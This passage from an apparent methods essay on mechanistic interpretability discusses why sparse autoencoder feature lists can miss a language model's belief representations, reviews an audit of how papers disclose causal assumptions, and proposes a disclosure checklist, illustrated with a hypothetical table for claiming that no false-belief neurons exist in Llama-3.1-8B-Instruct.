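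An autoencoder that explains 95% of the variance could still entirely miss a belief signal that accounts for 1%. The researcher can test for this by removing the remainder, $e$, and keeping the features. If accuracy falls much further on belief questions than on others, the list of features is missing something the network uses to answer belief questions.

A list of features can mislead even when it includes the relevant one. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that a specialised feature can activate in place of a broader one in some contexts. For example, a feature for false beliefs might stay inactive in stories about lost keys because a separate feature for lost keys carries that information. The false-belief feature would then look less general than the information it represents. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a search may also fail because of the choice of activations, the autoencoder's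 constraints, its training data or the way it encodes each input.

An autoencoder's settings can determine whether it finds the right features. In an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, one type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when allowed 20 features per input, but only 23.4% when allowed 50. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so a researcher cannot choose the setting by checking which one recovers them.

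A large list of features can still be incomplete. In 2025, Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, as Lin and Liu (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. An even larger autoencoder might add more. Even with a complete list, the researcher would still have to test features in combination, and 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs.

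*MIB* tested ways to locate specific variables, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, by swapping parts of the activations between inputs. Autoencoder features worked no better than the original numbers in the activations, and directions trained for each variable worked best overall. A feature list is therefore useful alongside a search for neurons or directions, but is a poor replacement for one.

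### What a report of absence should disclose

Lin and Liu examined whether ten interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The other four did not state them. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded all ten, so the numbers do not show how common the problem is.

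Two people then coded 30 papers and again recorded no such section. But they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text, so their null result adds little to the evidence from the ten papers.

Lin and Liu want papers to say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and what kind of evidence supports it. A section in the main text should then list the assumptions, say how to test each one or what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false. They point out that ablation may have no effect because a representation is spread out rather than absent. They acknowledge that authors could treat such a section as a formality.

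Asiaee's checklist adds the exact inputs, interventions and score; an interval instead of a single number; and a correction for testing many components. A report that claims a component is absent also needs to give the search's sensitivity, which is how often it would detect a component that exists. The table gives a hypothetical example.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | No set of up to 500 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is dedicated to false beliefs, with $\alpha$ at 20 points and $\beta$ at 5 |
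| Test questions | 1,200 new false-belief stories, with results for each type of story |
| Sets removed | The top 500 neurons by attribution score, the top 500 by a localiser, and the top 250 from each list together |
| Replacement activations | Zeros in one run and values from arithmetic questions in another, at every token |
| Largest loss on false beliefs | 6 points, with an upper bound of 9 after correcting for the number of sets |
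| Sensitivity | The search found 18 of 20 planted components that each cost at least 20 points, so the miss rate could be as high as 28% |
| False alarms | None in 20 networks without a planted component |
| Main assumption | No backup hid a larger loss. The researchers tested this by disabling the general mechanism before removing each set |
| Not covered | Larger sets of neurons, attention heads, and directions that no small set of neurons can isolate |
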